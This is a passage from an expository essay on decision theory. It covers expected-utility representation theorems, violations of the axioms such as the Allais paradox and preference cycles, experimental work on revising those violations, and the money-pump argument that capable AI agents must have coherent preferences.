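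Ramsey also never proved that his eight axioms were enough, and he named one of them without stating it. To offer someone a choice between whole courses of the world, he imagined persuading her that the experimenter had "the power of the Almighty", but in practice this would change the beliefs behind her choice, as an actual offer of peace in Syria would. Asking her to choose as if the options were available may reduce this problem. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, Ramsey stopped interpreting his probabilities psychologically and treated them instead as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

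### Savage's states and acts

The statistician Leonard Savage published a complete theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). It separates what the agent is uncertain about from what she cares about. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, illustrates the set-up with someone who has an appointment and can walk or take a bus. The *states* are heavy traffic and light traffic. If she takes the bus, she pays for a ticket and arrives very late in heavy traffic or early in light traffic. If she walks, she needs no ticket and arrives a little late in both states. These results are the *outcomes*, which Savage called consequences. An *act* assigns an outcome to each state, and an *event* is a set of states.

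Savage's agent ranks every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that could never occur. He imposed six axioms on this ranking:

- *Ordering.* The ranking is complete and transitive.
- *The sure-thing principle.* If two acts have the same outcomes in some event, the agent's preference between them does not depend on what those shared outcomes are. This does the work of independence without mentioning probabilities.
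- *State neutrality.* The agent ranks outcomes in the same order whichever event occurs, leaving aside events that she is certain will not occur.
- *Comparative probability.* If she would rather stake a prize on event E than on event F, she would also rather stake any other prize on E.
- *Non-triviality.* She is not indifferent between all acts.
- *Small events.* If she prefers one act to another, then for any outcome, however good or bad, she can divide the states into finitely many events such that putting that outcome in either act on any one of them leaves her preference unchanged.

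Savage defined comparative belief through bets. An agent considers heavy traffic more likely than rain if she would rather win a trip in the event of heavy traffic than in the event of rain. The first five axioms ensure that this ranking of events is complete and transitive, and that adding the same non-overlapping event to both sides of a comparison does not reverse it. The sixth guarantees events of arbitrarily small probability, which makes it possible to turn the ranking into numbers.

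An observer can measure her degree of belief in heavy traffic by comparing it with the results of coin tosses. Suppose she regards all 1,024 possible results of ten tosses as equally likely, and finds heavy traffic more likely than a set of 716 results but less likely than a set of 717. Her degree of belief is then between about 0.699 and 0.700, and further tosses narrow the range. Once every event has a probability, every act corresponds to a lottery, and Savage could use the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem to find the utilities. He therefore measured beliefs before utilities, while Ramsey measured utilities first.

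If the axioms hold, exactly one probability function P, combined with a utility function u that is unique up to its zero and unit, represents the preferences. The agent ranks act f at least as high as act g if and only if

P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)u(f(sₙ)) ≥ P(s₁)u(g(s₁)) + … + P(sₙ)u(g(sₙ)).

The sum here runs over the cells of a finite division of the states, within each of which both acts have constant outcomes.

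If belief is defined through bets, an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes cannot find rain more likely than snow, because she has no preference between winning a prize if it rains and winning it if it snows. Yet it seems she could care about nothing and still think rain more likely. Savage's non-triviality axiom excludes her from the theorem, but it doesn't fix this problem with the definition.

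A more practical problem arises when acts affect the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who enjoys smoking and is deciding whether to quit. If the states are a long life and a short life, and she would rather smoke in each, Savage's axioms imply that she should smoke. But smoking makes a short life more likely. Savage would have to define the states differently, perhaps by how her body would react to smoking. The observer would then need to know which states she considers independent of her acts, but the theorem was supposed to reveal her beliefs, not require information about them.

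### Anscombe and Aumann's simplification

In 1963 Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann shortened Savage's argument by bringing known probabilities back in. Their acts assign each state a lottery rather than a single outcome, like a bet on a horse race that pays out in spins of a roulette wheel. To measure how strongly the agent believes traffic will be heavy, we can offer her a choice between getting the trip if traffic is heavy and an ordinary lottery for the same trip, then vary the chance of winning the lottery until she is indifferent between the two. If that happens at a chance of 0.7, her degree of belief in heavy traffic is 0.7. This approach does not require endlessly divisible events, and it works with as few as two states.

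The proof is short because these acts form a mixture space. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state, so Herstein and Milnor's theorem gives a linear utility function U for whole acts. With finitely many states, linearity lets us split U into one part per state:

U(f) = U₁(f(s₁)) + … + Uₙ(f(sₙ)).

Anscombe and Aumann then add monotonicity, the condition that f is at least as good as g if, in every state, the lottery that f gives is at least as good as the one that g gives. This makes each Uₛ equal to a common utility function u multiplied by a number kₛ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. No kₛ is negative, and if the agent is not indifferent between all acts, at least one is positive. Dividing each kₛ by their total then gives weights that add up to 1, which Anscombe and Aumann interpret as her probabilities for the states.

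### Why choices do not reveal unique beliefs

The interpretation of the weights is an assumption, because some or all of a weight could belong to the utilities. Consider two agents. The first gives heavy and light traffic a probability of ½ each and has the same utility function u in both states. The second gives heavy traffic a probability of ¼ and light traffic ¾, but her utilities are 2u in heavy traffic and ⅔u in light traffic. For an act with outcome X in heavy traffic and Y in light traffic, the second agent's expected utility is

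¼ × 2u(X) + ¾ × ⅔u(Y) = ½u(X) + ½u(Y),

which is also the first agent's. With the trip at 1, the book at 0.6 and nothing at 0, both agents value a trip only in heavy traffic at 0.5. Both value the book at 0.6, which for the second agent is ¼ × 1.2 + ¾ × 0.4. Both therefore take the book, and no other choice between acts can distinguish them either.

The same construction works for other beliefs. If the first agent assigns probability p to a state, we can instead assign that state any other positive probability q and multiply her utilities in it by p/q. As long as utilities may vary with the state, her choices are compatible with every assignment of positive probabilities to the states she considers possible.

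State neutrality does not solve the problem, because it requires only that the agent rank outcomes in the same order in every state, and 2u and ⅔u give the same order. The second agent satisfies all the axioms that the first does, both Savage's and those of Anscombe and Aumann. Their theorems establish unique probabilities only among representations whose utility function is the same in every state. If a trip matters three times as much to her when traffic is heavy, an observer who assumes constant utility will conclude that she thinks heavy and light traffic equally likely, when in fact she gives heavy traffic a probability of only ¼. Asking her how likely she thinks heavy traffic is could reveal the mistake, but her answer would be evidence beyond her choices.

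Describing the outcomes more finely replaces one difficulty with another. If lemonade on a hot day and lemonade on a cold day count as different outcomes, then no outcome occurs in both kinds of weather, and the observer has no common prize. Ramsey's agent provides the missing comparison by ranking a trip with heavy traffic against the same trip with light traffic, but these are states of the world that nobody can offer her.

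### Jeffrey and Bolker

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1965) dropped the split between acts, states and outcomes. His agent has beliefs and desires about propositions, and an act is simply a proposition that she can make true. If p₁, …, pₙ are the mutually exclusive ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

Des(p) = Des(p₁)P(p₁ | p) + … + Des(pₙ)P(pₙ | p),

where P(p₁ | p) is the probability of p₁ given p.

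The formula can be applied to the smoker's choice without redrawing the states. Suppose smoking has a desirability of 10 with a long life and 2 with a short one, and quitting has 9 and 1. Smoking is then better whether her life is long or short. But if the probability of a long life is 0.5 given that she smokes and 0.8 given that she quits, smoking has an overall desirability of 6 and quitting has 7.4.

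The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for Jeffrey's theory. It requires completeness, transitivity and continuity, along with two less familiar axioms. *Averaging* places "p or q", for incompatible p and q, between p and q in the ranking, or level with them if they are equally good. *Impartiality* tests for equal probability. Suppose p and q are incompatible and equally good, and r is better than either and incompatible with both. If "p or r" is exactly as good as "q or r", then p and q must be equally probable, since otherwise r would have more weight when combined with the less probable one, making that combination better. The axiom requires the test to give the same result for every other suitable r. Jeffrey admitted that it lacked independent appeal, writing that "The axiom is there because we need it". The theorem also assumes that every proposition can be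 divided into more specific ones without end.

In return, the agent needs no preferences about impossible acts, but her preferences determine less. Suppose rain and dry weather each have probability ½, with desirabilities of −1 and 1, so the average over everything is 0, and suppose no proposition has a desirability of −2 or less. Now give every proposition q the new values

P′(q) = P(q)(1 + ½Des(q)) and Des′(q) = Des(q)/(1 + ½Des(q)).

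Dry weather now has probability ¾ and desirability ⅔, while rain has probability ¼ and desirability −2. Jeffrey's formula still holds, because probability times desirability is unchanged for every proposition. The ranking is also unchanged, because a higher old desirability always gives a higher new one. So the same preferences fit an agent who thinks rain and dry weather equally likely and one who thinks dry weather three times as likely as rain. Such rescaling fails only if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, since some probabilities would then be negative.

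This lack of uniqueness may be one reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory, since many of them distrust claims about beliefs that go beyond preferences. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the theory gets this right, because we should not expect reasonable conditions on preferences to fix every belief. We can restore uniqueness by adding axioms about which propositions the agent finds more likely, as Joyce suggests, or by extending her preferences to conditional propositions, as Richard Bradley showed in 1998.

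### Leaving the states and outcomes open

In Savage's framework and in Anscombe and Aumann's, the observer draws up the table of states and outcomes. If the agent sees the problem differently, her choices may appear to break the axioms only because they don't fit that table. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2021), in *Constructive Decision Theory*, therefore start from choices as a person might describe them, such as "if the radio reports a jam, walk, else take the bus". They treat these as short programs built from basic actions and tests, which are statements about the world.

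Their main axiom is *cancellation*. Take two equally long lists of programs that contain the same actions, the same number of times, whatever the results of the tests. If each program in the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the last program in the second list is at least as good as the last in the first. For example, compare these lists:

- "take the bus" and "walk";
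- "if there is a jam, take the bus, else walk" and "if there is a jam, walk, else take the bus".

Whether or not there is a jam, each list contains one bus ride and one walk. If the agent ranks "take the bus" at least as high as the first program in the second list, cancellation requires her to rank the second program in that list at least as high as "walk". Both comparisons depend only on what she prefers when there is no jam, so cancellation has the same effect here as the sure-thing principle.

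Blume and colleagues prove that a complete ranking of programs satisfies cancellation if and only if it is a ranking by expected utility for some set of states, set of outcomes, probability function and utility function. The states can be the combinations of test results that the agent considers possible. With a stronger form of cancellation, the theorem also covers incomplete preferences. One program then counts as at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability–utility pair in a certain set.

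The approach can represent people whose choices depend on wording. McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. 18 per cent preferred radiation when the outcomes were described by the number of survivors, and 44 per cent did when the same outcomes were described by the number of deaths. Someone who does not connect "90 of 100 live" with "10 of 100 die" treats them as separate tests, so she can switch treatments when the wording changes and still maximise expected utility over her own states.

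This flexibility leaves very little fixed. Suppose an agent prefers the bus to "bus if there is a jam, else walk", prefers that to "walk if there is a jam, else bus", and likes walking least. With one outcome for the bus and another for walking, any probability of a jam above ½ fits. The observer could also count a bus ride in a jam and a bus ride on a clear road as different outcomes. This relabelling turns a state-dependent utility function into an ordinary one. Blume and colleagues conclude that it makes sense to talk of beliefs and desires here only if something outside the theory justifies the choice of outcomes. When they fix the outcomes in advance, for example as insurance payouts, they have to add an axiom that the agent ranks those outcomes the same way regardless of the test results.

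The table compares the theorems. All except the last assume a complete ranking.

| Theorem | What the agent ranks | Main further requirements | What the preferences determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Neumann–Morgenstern | Lotteries with known probabilities | Independence and continuity | Utilities, up to zero and unit |
| Ramsey | Outcomes and gambles on propositions | A neutral proposition with probability ½; infinitely many outcomes | Utilities, up to zero and unit, then probabilities; Ramsey gave no full proof |
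| Savage | Every assignment of outcomes to states | Sure-thing principle, state neutrality, comparative probability; arbitrarily small events | Unique probabilities if utility is the same in every state; utilities up to zero and unit |
| Anscombe–Aumann | Assignments of lotteries to states | Independence, continuity and monotonicity; known probabilities within lotteries | The same as Savage, but with finitely many states |
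| Jeffrey–Bolker | Propositions, including acts | Averaging, impartiality and continuity; endlessly divisible propositions | Usually many pairs of probability and desirability functions |
| Blume and colleagues | Programs built from actions and tests | Cancellation | That some states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities fit, but not which |

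## What kind of representation is left when an axiom fails

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem holds in both directions, so an agent who violates even one of the four axioms has no expected-utility representation. Her preferences may still have enough structure for a weaker representation, and how much structure remains depends on which axiom fails.

### Options the agent cannot compare

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether an agent should be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Suppose a charity director can fund either project and prefers neither. She may be indifferent between them, or she may have no ranking of them, and only the lack of a ranking violates completeness.

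Philosophers distinguish the two by slightly improving one option. Call the literacy project L and the health project H, and let L⁺ be the literacy project with a free dictionary for each new reader. The director prefers L⁺ to L. If she were indifferent between L and H, transitivity would require her to prefer L⁺ to H, just as someone who is indifferent between two £10 notes prefers either note plus a penny to the other. If she still has no preference between L⁺ and H, she was not indifferent between L and H. The test assumes that her preferences are transitive and that she notices the improvement.

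An observer who sees only choices can easily miss a failure of completeness. The Encyclopedia points out that if preferences are dispositions to choose, completeness holds automatically, because the director has to fund something. But she might then pick L over H on Monday and H over L⁺ on Tuesday, while always taking L⁺ over L. These picks form a cycle, so an observer who treats each one as a preference will record a failure of transitivity, when in fact the director has no ranking of L and H. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck 2022) reports an experiment on several other axioms and acknowledges that its design cannot identify indifference. Experiments that make people choose one of two lotteries are therefore poor evidence of how often completeness fails.

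Robert Aumann, who called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, proved in 1962 that one utility function can still respect every strict preference of an agent like the director. But that function also ranks the options she can't compare, so nobody could recover her preferences from it. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this by using a set of functions. If preferences over lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set of utility functions such that

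P ≿ Q if and only if, for every u in the set, the expected value of u is at least as high for P as for Q.

Their result covers any finite set of outcomes and many infinite ones. For the director, two functions may be enough. Give funding both projects a utility of 1 and funding neither a utility of 0, and let the other values be:

| | L | L⁺ | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| u₂ | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

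Both functions rank L⁺ above L, so the director prefers L⁺. They rank L and H differently, and also L⁺ and H, so she has no preference in either case. In the proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, every option matched exactly one gamble on the best and worst outcomes, but here L has no match. She prefers a gamble on funding both projects to L if the gamble's chance of success is 0.6 or more, and prefers L if the chance is 0.4 or less. Between those limits she cannot compare them.

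The set of functions records that L⁺ is better than L by 0.05 on either way of weighing the projects. Giving each option a range of utilities instead, such as 0.40 to 0.60 for L and 0.45 to 0.65 for L⁺, would lose this information. These ranges overlap, so if an option were better only when its whole range lay above the other's, the director would not prefer L⁺ to L. *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) shows that a representation by utility intervals needs sure-thing axioms of its own.

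The set is unique only in a limited sense. Adding the average of u₁ and u₂ leaves the represented ranking unchanged, because the average agrees with them wherever they agree with each other. Each function in the set also gives the director one way to complete her ranking. According to the Encyclopedia, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that such a completion be possible. The representation does not determine what she should do when the functions disagree.

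### Priorities that no amount of something else can outweigh

A person who ranks cars by safety, and compares comfort only when two cars are equally safe, has *lexicographic* preferences. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their second letter only when the first letters match. Such preferences are complete and transitive, but if safety and comfort can each take any value on a continuous scale, no real-valued function can represent them, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954.

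Suppose such a function u existed. For each level of safety s, take a comfortable car and an uncomfortable one. The comfortable car has the higher utility, so there is a gap between their two numbers, and every gap contains a fraction. Both cars at any higher level of safety are better than both cars at s, so the gaps at the two levels do not overlap, and they contain different fractions. Every level of safety therefore has its own fraction. But fractions can be listed in a sequence and the points on a continuous scale cannot, so there are more levels of safety than fractions, and u cannot exist. If safety and comfort came only in whole-number grades, the argument would fail, and the weighting method for countable sets would give a utility function.

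Lotteries can produce the same problem with only three outcomes. Suppose a driver could return a library book across town, stay at home with it, or die in a crash. She always prefers the lottery with the lower chance of death, however small the difference. If those chances are equal, she prefers the one with the higher chance of returning the book. Her preferences violate continuity, because she would rather stay at home than accept any chance of death. Both chances can vary continuously, so Debreu's argument applies, and she has no real-valued utility function over lotteries, not even an ordinal one.

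A pair of numbers does represent her preferences:

(−chance of death, chance of returning the book).

Suppose an agent ranks lotteries by two expected utilities, comparing the second only if the first are equal. Her preferences satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with a third shrinks the differences in both expected utilities by the same factor. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that any preferences satisfying completeness, transitivity and independence, even without continuity, can be represented by an ordered list of expected utilities compared in this way. With n outcomes, the list needs at most n − 1 entries.

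Evidence that anyone has such preferences is hard to find. Suppose the driver refuses a one-in-a-million chance of death. If staying at home has utility 0, returning the book 1 and dying −D, an expected-utility maximiser would also refuse when D is above 999,999. If she also refuses a one-in-a-billion chance, D only has to be larger. No finite number of refusals can therefore show that continuity fails. A single short drive for a small benefit, however, shows that her priority on survival is not absolute. If it were absolute, the second entry would hardly ever matter, because almost any two things she could do differ slightly in their chance of killing her.

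### The Allais choices

Researchers have recorded many more violations of independence. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known test in the early 1950s. In the version below, which uses a draw from 100 numbered tickets, a person chooses first between A and B, and then between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
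| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D, because they will probably win nothing anyway and a 10 per cent chance of £5 million looks better than an 11 per cent chance of £1 million. To see whether a utility function could fit, write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the three prizes. Choosing A over B requires

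u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0). Choosing D over C requires

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0).

Subtracting 0.89u(0) gives 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1), which contradicts the first result. No values of u(0), u(1) and u(5) satisfy both inequalities, so neither great caution nor a very low value for the fifth million can reconcile them. Independence applies because, in the table, A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, and the remaining columns are identical in the two choices. Someone might reply that winning nothing after turning down a certain million is a worse outcome than winning nothing otherwise, which raises the separate question of how to describe outcomes.

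In 1952 Allais gave Savage two choices between gambles, and Savage's answers violated the independence axiom. Savage later reversed one of his preferences and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, made choices of this kind central to their critique of expected utility as a description of behaviour. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, later examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when people see overall probabilities instead of a gamble in stages. In some designs the pattern tends to reverse, and people choose B and C. That pair also violates independence, by the same algebra with the inequalities reversed. The fragility is therefore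 stronger evidence against a universal attraction to certainty than it is for expected utility.

A related test scales the probabilities down. Suppose an agent prefers the book for certain to a 0.8 chance of the trip, but prefers a 0.2 chance of the trip to a 0.25 chance of the book. If the trip has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, her first choice requires the book's utility to be above 0.8, and her second requires it to be below 0.8. Economists call this the common-ratio effect, because both probabilities are divided by the same number, here four. In *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022) found across 143 designs and 14,909 observations that this effect also depends systematically on the design, and appears more often when the probabilities shrink by a large factor.

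Monkeys also violate the independence axiom. *Comparison of independence axiom violations across primates* (2025) matched the payoffs for humans and monkeys and found violations in both species over a broad range of reward probabilities. The fitted utility functions were mostly risk-averse for humans and risk-seeking for monkeys.

### Weighting probabilities by rank

An agent who makes the Allais choices may still have a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of lotteries, and then some function ranks them correctly. It just isn't an expected value. In 1982 John Quiggin proposed a *rank-dependent* form. List the outcomes from worst to best as x₁, …, xₙ. The value of a lottery is

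u(x₁) + r(p₂)(u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(pₙ)(u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)),

where pₖ is the probability of getting xₖ or something better, and r is an increasing function with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility.

Let r(p) = p², so that the agent gives little weight to improvements she is unlikely to get, and let the utilities be 0 for nothing, 1 for £1 million and 2 for £5 million. Then

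- A is worth 1;
- B is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × (2 − 1) = 0.9901;
- C is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121;
- D is worth 0.10² × 2 = 0.02.

She chooses A and D. Changing tickets 12 to 100 from £1 million to nothing matters to her because it changes their rank from the middle prize in B to the worst in D. The theory keeps independence only for cases where the shared part of two lotteries can change without changing the order of the outcomes.

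Quiggin offered his theory to describe how people choose. The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a similar formula, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as an account of rational choice. On her view, a person can reasonably care about how good and bad results are spread across the possibilities, as well as how much she values each result, and r describes how she makes that trade-off. Critics reply that if two options give the same result on a ticket, that ticket provides no reason to prefer one to the other.

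The choice of theory also changes the utilities. Suppose an agent is indifferent between the book and a 0.6 chance of the trip. Expected utility theory assigns the book a utility of 0.6, while rank-dependent theory with r(p) = p² assigns it 0.36. The same indifference can come from someone who values the book fairly highly and weights outcomes by their probabilities, or from someone who values it much less but dislikes risk. Observing more choices can separate the utility function u from the weighting function r, but only if the rank-dependent form is correct.

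Tversky and Kahneman's (1992) cumulative prospect theory combines rank-dependent weights with a value function that is steeper for losses than for gains. There is evidence, however, that people do not always follow a rank-dependent rule. *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* reports an experiment in which splitting the outcomes removed the Allais pattern. Listing a certain £1 million as three separate chances of £1 million, as the table of tickets does, is an example of splitting. It leaves the overall probabilities unchanged, so it should make no difference to anyone who follows a rank-dependent rule. Someone whose choice does change has no single ranking of lotteries, so a function can represent their preferences only if it also takes the wording into account.

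### Cycles

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they put on them. Participants saw pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. For instance, someone might choose a 0.9 chance of £10 over a 0.2 chance of £50, but price the first at £8 and the second at £12. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that real incentives would remove the reversals, but reported in 1979 that they persisted.

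If the prices are sums that the participant finds exactly as good as the bets, her preferences form a cycle:

safe bet ≻ long shot ~ £12 ≻ £8 ~ safe bet.

But people may overstate the price of the long shot because the question is about money and the £50 stands out. In 1990 Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations and attributed most reversals to this overpricing and a small share to intransitive preferences. The participant then ranks the bets one way when she chooses and another way when she sets prices. Each ranking might have its own utility function, but no single function fits both.

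Neither a single utility function nor the director's set of functions can represent a strict cycle. If every function in the set puts X above Y and Y above Z, every function also puts X above Z. The driver's ordered lists and the rank-dependent formula fail too, because any method that scores options separately and then compares the scores transitively excludes cycles.

What can survive is a function of two options at once. In regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published in 1982, the agent compares what she gets with what the other option would have given her in the same state. Let three bets depend on the roll of a die:

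| | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| Y | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| Z | £20 | £0 | £10 |

Suppose the agent's regret or relief grows with the square of the difference between what her bet pays and what the other would have paid. If she chooses X over Y, she faces two possible regrets of 10² = 100 each and one possible relief of 20² = 400, so she prefers X. By the same calculation, she prefers Y to Z and Z to X. All three bets give equal chances of £0, £10 and £20, so an expected-utility maximiser would be indifferent between them. The regret function predicts each choice between two bets, but it assigns no value to X alone and does not determine what she chooses when all three are on offer.

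Regret can even lead people to choose an option with worse odds. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of lotteries that Loomes and others tested in 1992. The first lottery gives at least as high a chance as the second of paying any given sum or more. But in one state the first pays nothing while the second pays the top prize, and 42 per cent of 90 participants chose the second.

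### Whether people correct their violations

Savage's change of mind suggests treating violations as slips. If people want to satisfy the axioms, a utility function might describe the preferences they would have on reflection. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested this with 110 participants, mostly students. They first offered participants each axiom as a rule that would make certain choices for them, with real money at stake. They also offered "control" rules requiring the opposite, to check whether people accept whatever an experimenter suggests. About 83 per cent accepted independence and 14 per cent accepted its opposite. The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier studies had used to produce violations. Finally, Nielsen and Rehbeck showed them each conflict between a rule and their choices, and let them change either, both or neither.

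In Nielsen and Rehbeck's study, 75 per cent of the participants who accepted the independence axiom broke it at least once. Across all six axioms, participants resolved conflicts between their lottery choices and an axiom they had accepted by changing the choices in 47 per cent of cases and by giving up the axiom in 13 per cent. They left the conflict unresolved in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes, though they caution against generalising.

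Revision rates differed widely between axioms. Participants revised their choices in 66 per cent of the conflicts with transitivity, but in only 34 per cent of those with independence. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment, participants revised their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. We would expect this if some people adjust their choices to any rule they have accepted.

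Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data axiom by axiom. When revising, participants favoured only two axioms over their opposites, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second requires someone who picks an option from three to pick it again when one of the others is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, although the average revision rate was only 21 per cent, against 7 per cent for the opposite rule. They add that in two of the three transitivity tests one lottery was clearly better than the others, so the violations were probably lapses of attention and easy to recognise.

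They interpret the result for independence as a rejection of the axiom, and cite Slovic and Tversky's 1974 finding that violations persisted after people had read an argument against them. But they also suggest that people may not understand how a rule about mixtures applies to their choices. The low revision rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters for the theory because someone who doesn't see the conflict has not decided that the axiom is wrong.

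Herweg and colleagues removed the control rules, whose presence may have made the real axioms look more attractive by comparison, and let participants revisit all their choices. They counted a violation as a mistake if the participant ended up both following and endorsing the axiom, and as intentional if she ended up doing neither. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional. This figure is not an estimate for everyday decisions, because they did not test independence for mixtures in general and they chose lotteries that give a person who fears regret a reason to break the axioms. It does show that some people still violate the axioms after reconsidering their choices.

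### What "approximately" can mean

If nearly everyone breaks some axiom sometimes, the theorems apply to real agents only approximately. One measure of how closely they apply is the smallest share of choices that an observer must discard before the rest fit a utility function. For the Allais choices, discarding either one is enough, which is half of the data if the observer saw only those two, but 1 per cent if the observer also saw 98 others that needed no discarding. A low share also means little if the choices were easy. Nielsen and Rehbeck picked their questions to produce as many violations as possible, while a questionnaire of questions with obvious answers would make almost anyone look consistent.

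Another measure is how much expected utility the agent gives up. If u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 1.1, A and B have the same expected utility, and so do C and D, so an agent who chooses A and D gives up nothing. On this measure the Allais choices, taken alone, are as close to expected utility as they could be. But if the same agent also prefers an even chance of £5 million to a 0.6 chance of £1 million, and that choice is not a mistake, u(5) must be above 1.2. By choosing A over B she then gives up more than 0.01, or over 1 per cent of the utility of £1 million. An observer therefore has to fit one utility function to many choices before the size of an error is informative.

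A third approach treats choice as partly random. The agent usually takes the option with higher expected utility, but errs more often when the options are close. Once the observer accounts for the gaps in expected utility, nothing else about the lotteries should help predict her errors. If she keeps choosing A and D although her other choices show wide gaps in the opposite direction, adding more noise will hide a pattern that a rank-dependent function could predict. Anyone who claims that an agent approximately maximises expected utility therefore needs to specify which choices the claim covers, how large the allowed errors are and how well rival functions fit the same choices.

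## Whether capable agents must have consistent preferences

Researchers who fit a utility function to people or monkeys first have to watch them choose. Some writers on artificial intelligence attribute one in advance, to agents that nobody has built yet, because they expect any sufficiently capable agent to have consistent preferences. Steve Omohundro argued this about self-improving AI systems in 2007, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed the idea. In outline, the argument is:

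1. If an agent's preferences have no expected-utility representation, a series of offers can lead it into a dominated choice, which leaves it worse off by its own ranking than another choice open to it.
2. Capable agents avoid dominated choices.
3. Therefore the preferences of capable agents have an expected-utility representation.

The conclusion is only about whether a utility function can represent an agent's preferences, so it could be true of Anna, who follows a card, as well as of an agent that calculates. Premise 1 is supported mainly by money pumps, which are series of trades that the agent finds individually acceptable but that leave it worse off by its own ranking.

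### A pump for cyclic preferences

Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea. She has a cup of tea, and a trader offers her milk for it. She accepts. He then offers her coffee for the milk, and she accepts that too. He then offers to return her tea in exchange for the coffee and 10p. If she prefers tea to coffee by enough to pay 10p, she accepts, and she now has the tea she started with and 10p less. The trader can then start again.

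If she knows about all three offers in advance, she can avoid the loss by reasoning backwards. Once she had coffee, she would pay for the tea, so taking the coffee would leave her with tea and 10p less. She prefers milk to that, so she would refuse the coffee and keep the milk. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her milk, which she prefers to tea, so she accepts it and pays nothing.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that a convincing pump must work on an agent who knows the whole set-up, since losing to a better-informed trader need not be a sign of irrational preferences. He therefore changes the order of the offers:

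- The customer can pay 10p to keep her tea and receive no more offers.
- If she refuses, she can swap the tea for coffee.
- If she refuses that too, she can swap the tea for milk.

She would accept the milk at the end, so the offer of coffee is really a choice between coffee and milk, and she would take the coffee. At the start, she is therefore choosing between her own tea for 10p and a free coffee. This time her foresight leads her to pay the 10p, although she could have kept the tea for nothing by refusing all three offers.

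An older money pump, which repeated any offer the agent refused, also worked on agents with foresight. But it depended on the assumption that an agent who had chosen irrationally would still trust herself to choose rationally later. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020) removes this assumption by using a series of offers in which the choice recommended by backward reasoning ends the series.

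These pumps give a capable agent who deals with such traders a good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but an expected-utility representation requires much more than the absence of cycles.

### What the cited theorems assume

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems cited in support of premise 1 states it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey don't mention dominated choices. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't restrict her preferences. Cox's theorem is also about beliefs. The complete class theorem does show that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to all possible circumstances. But it assumes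 that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Yudkowsky replied that money pumps can supply both missing conditions. If an agent had cyclic preferences, he would charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped complete a cycle, and the agent would presumably not object because it had no preference. He argued that these pumps, together with the complete class theorem, give the theorem that Thornley said did not exist. He also asked for an example of a powerful agent that avoided dominated choices but that nobody could view as maximising expected utility.

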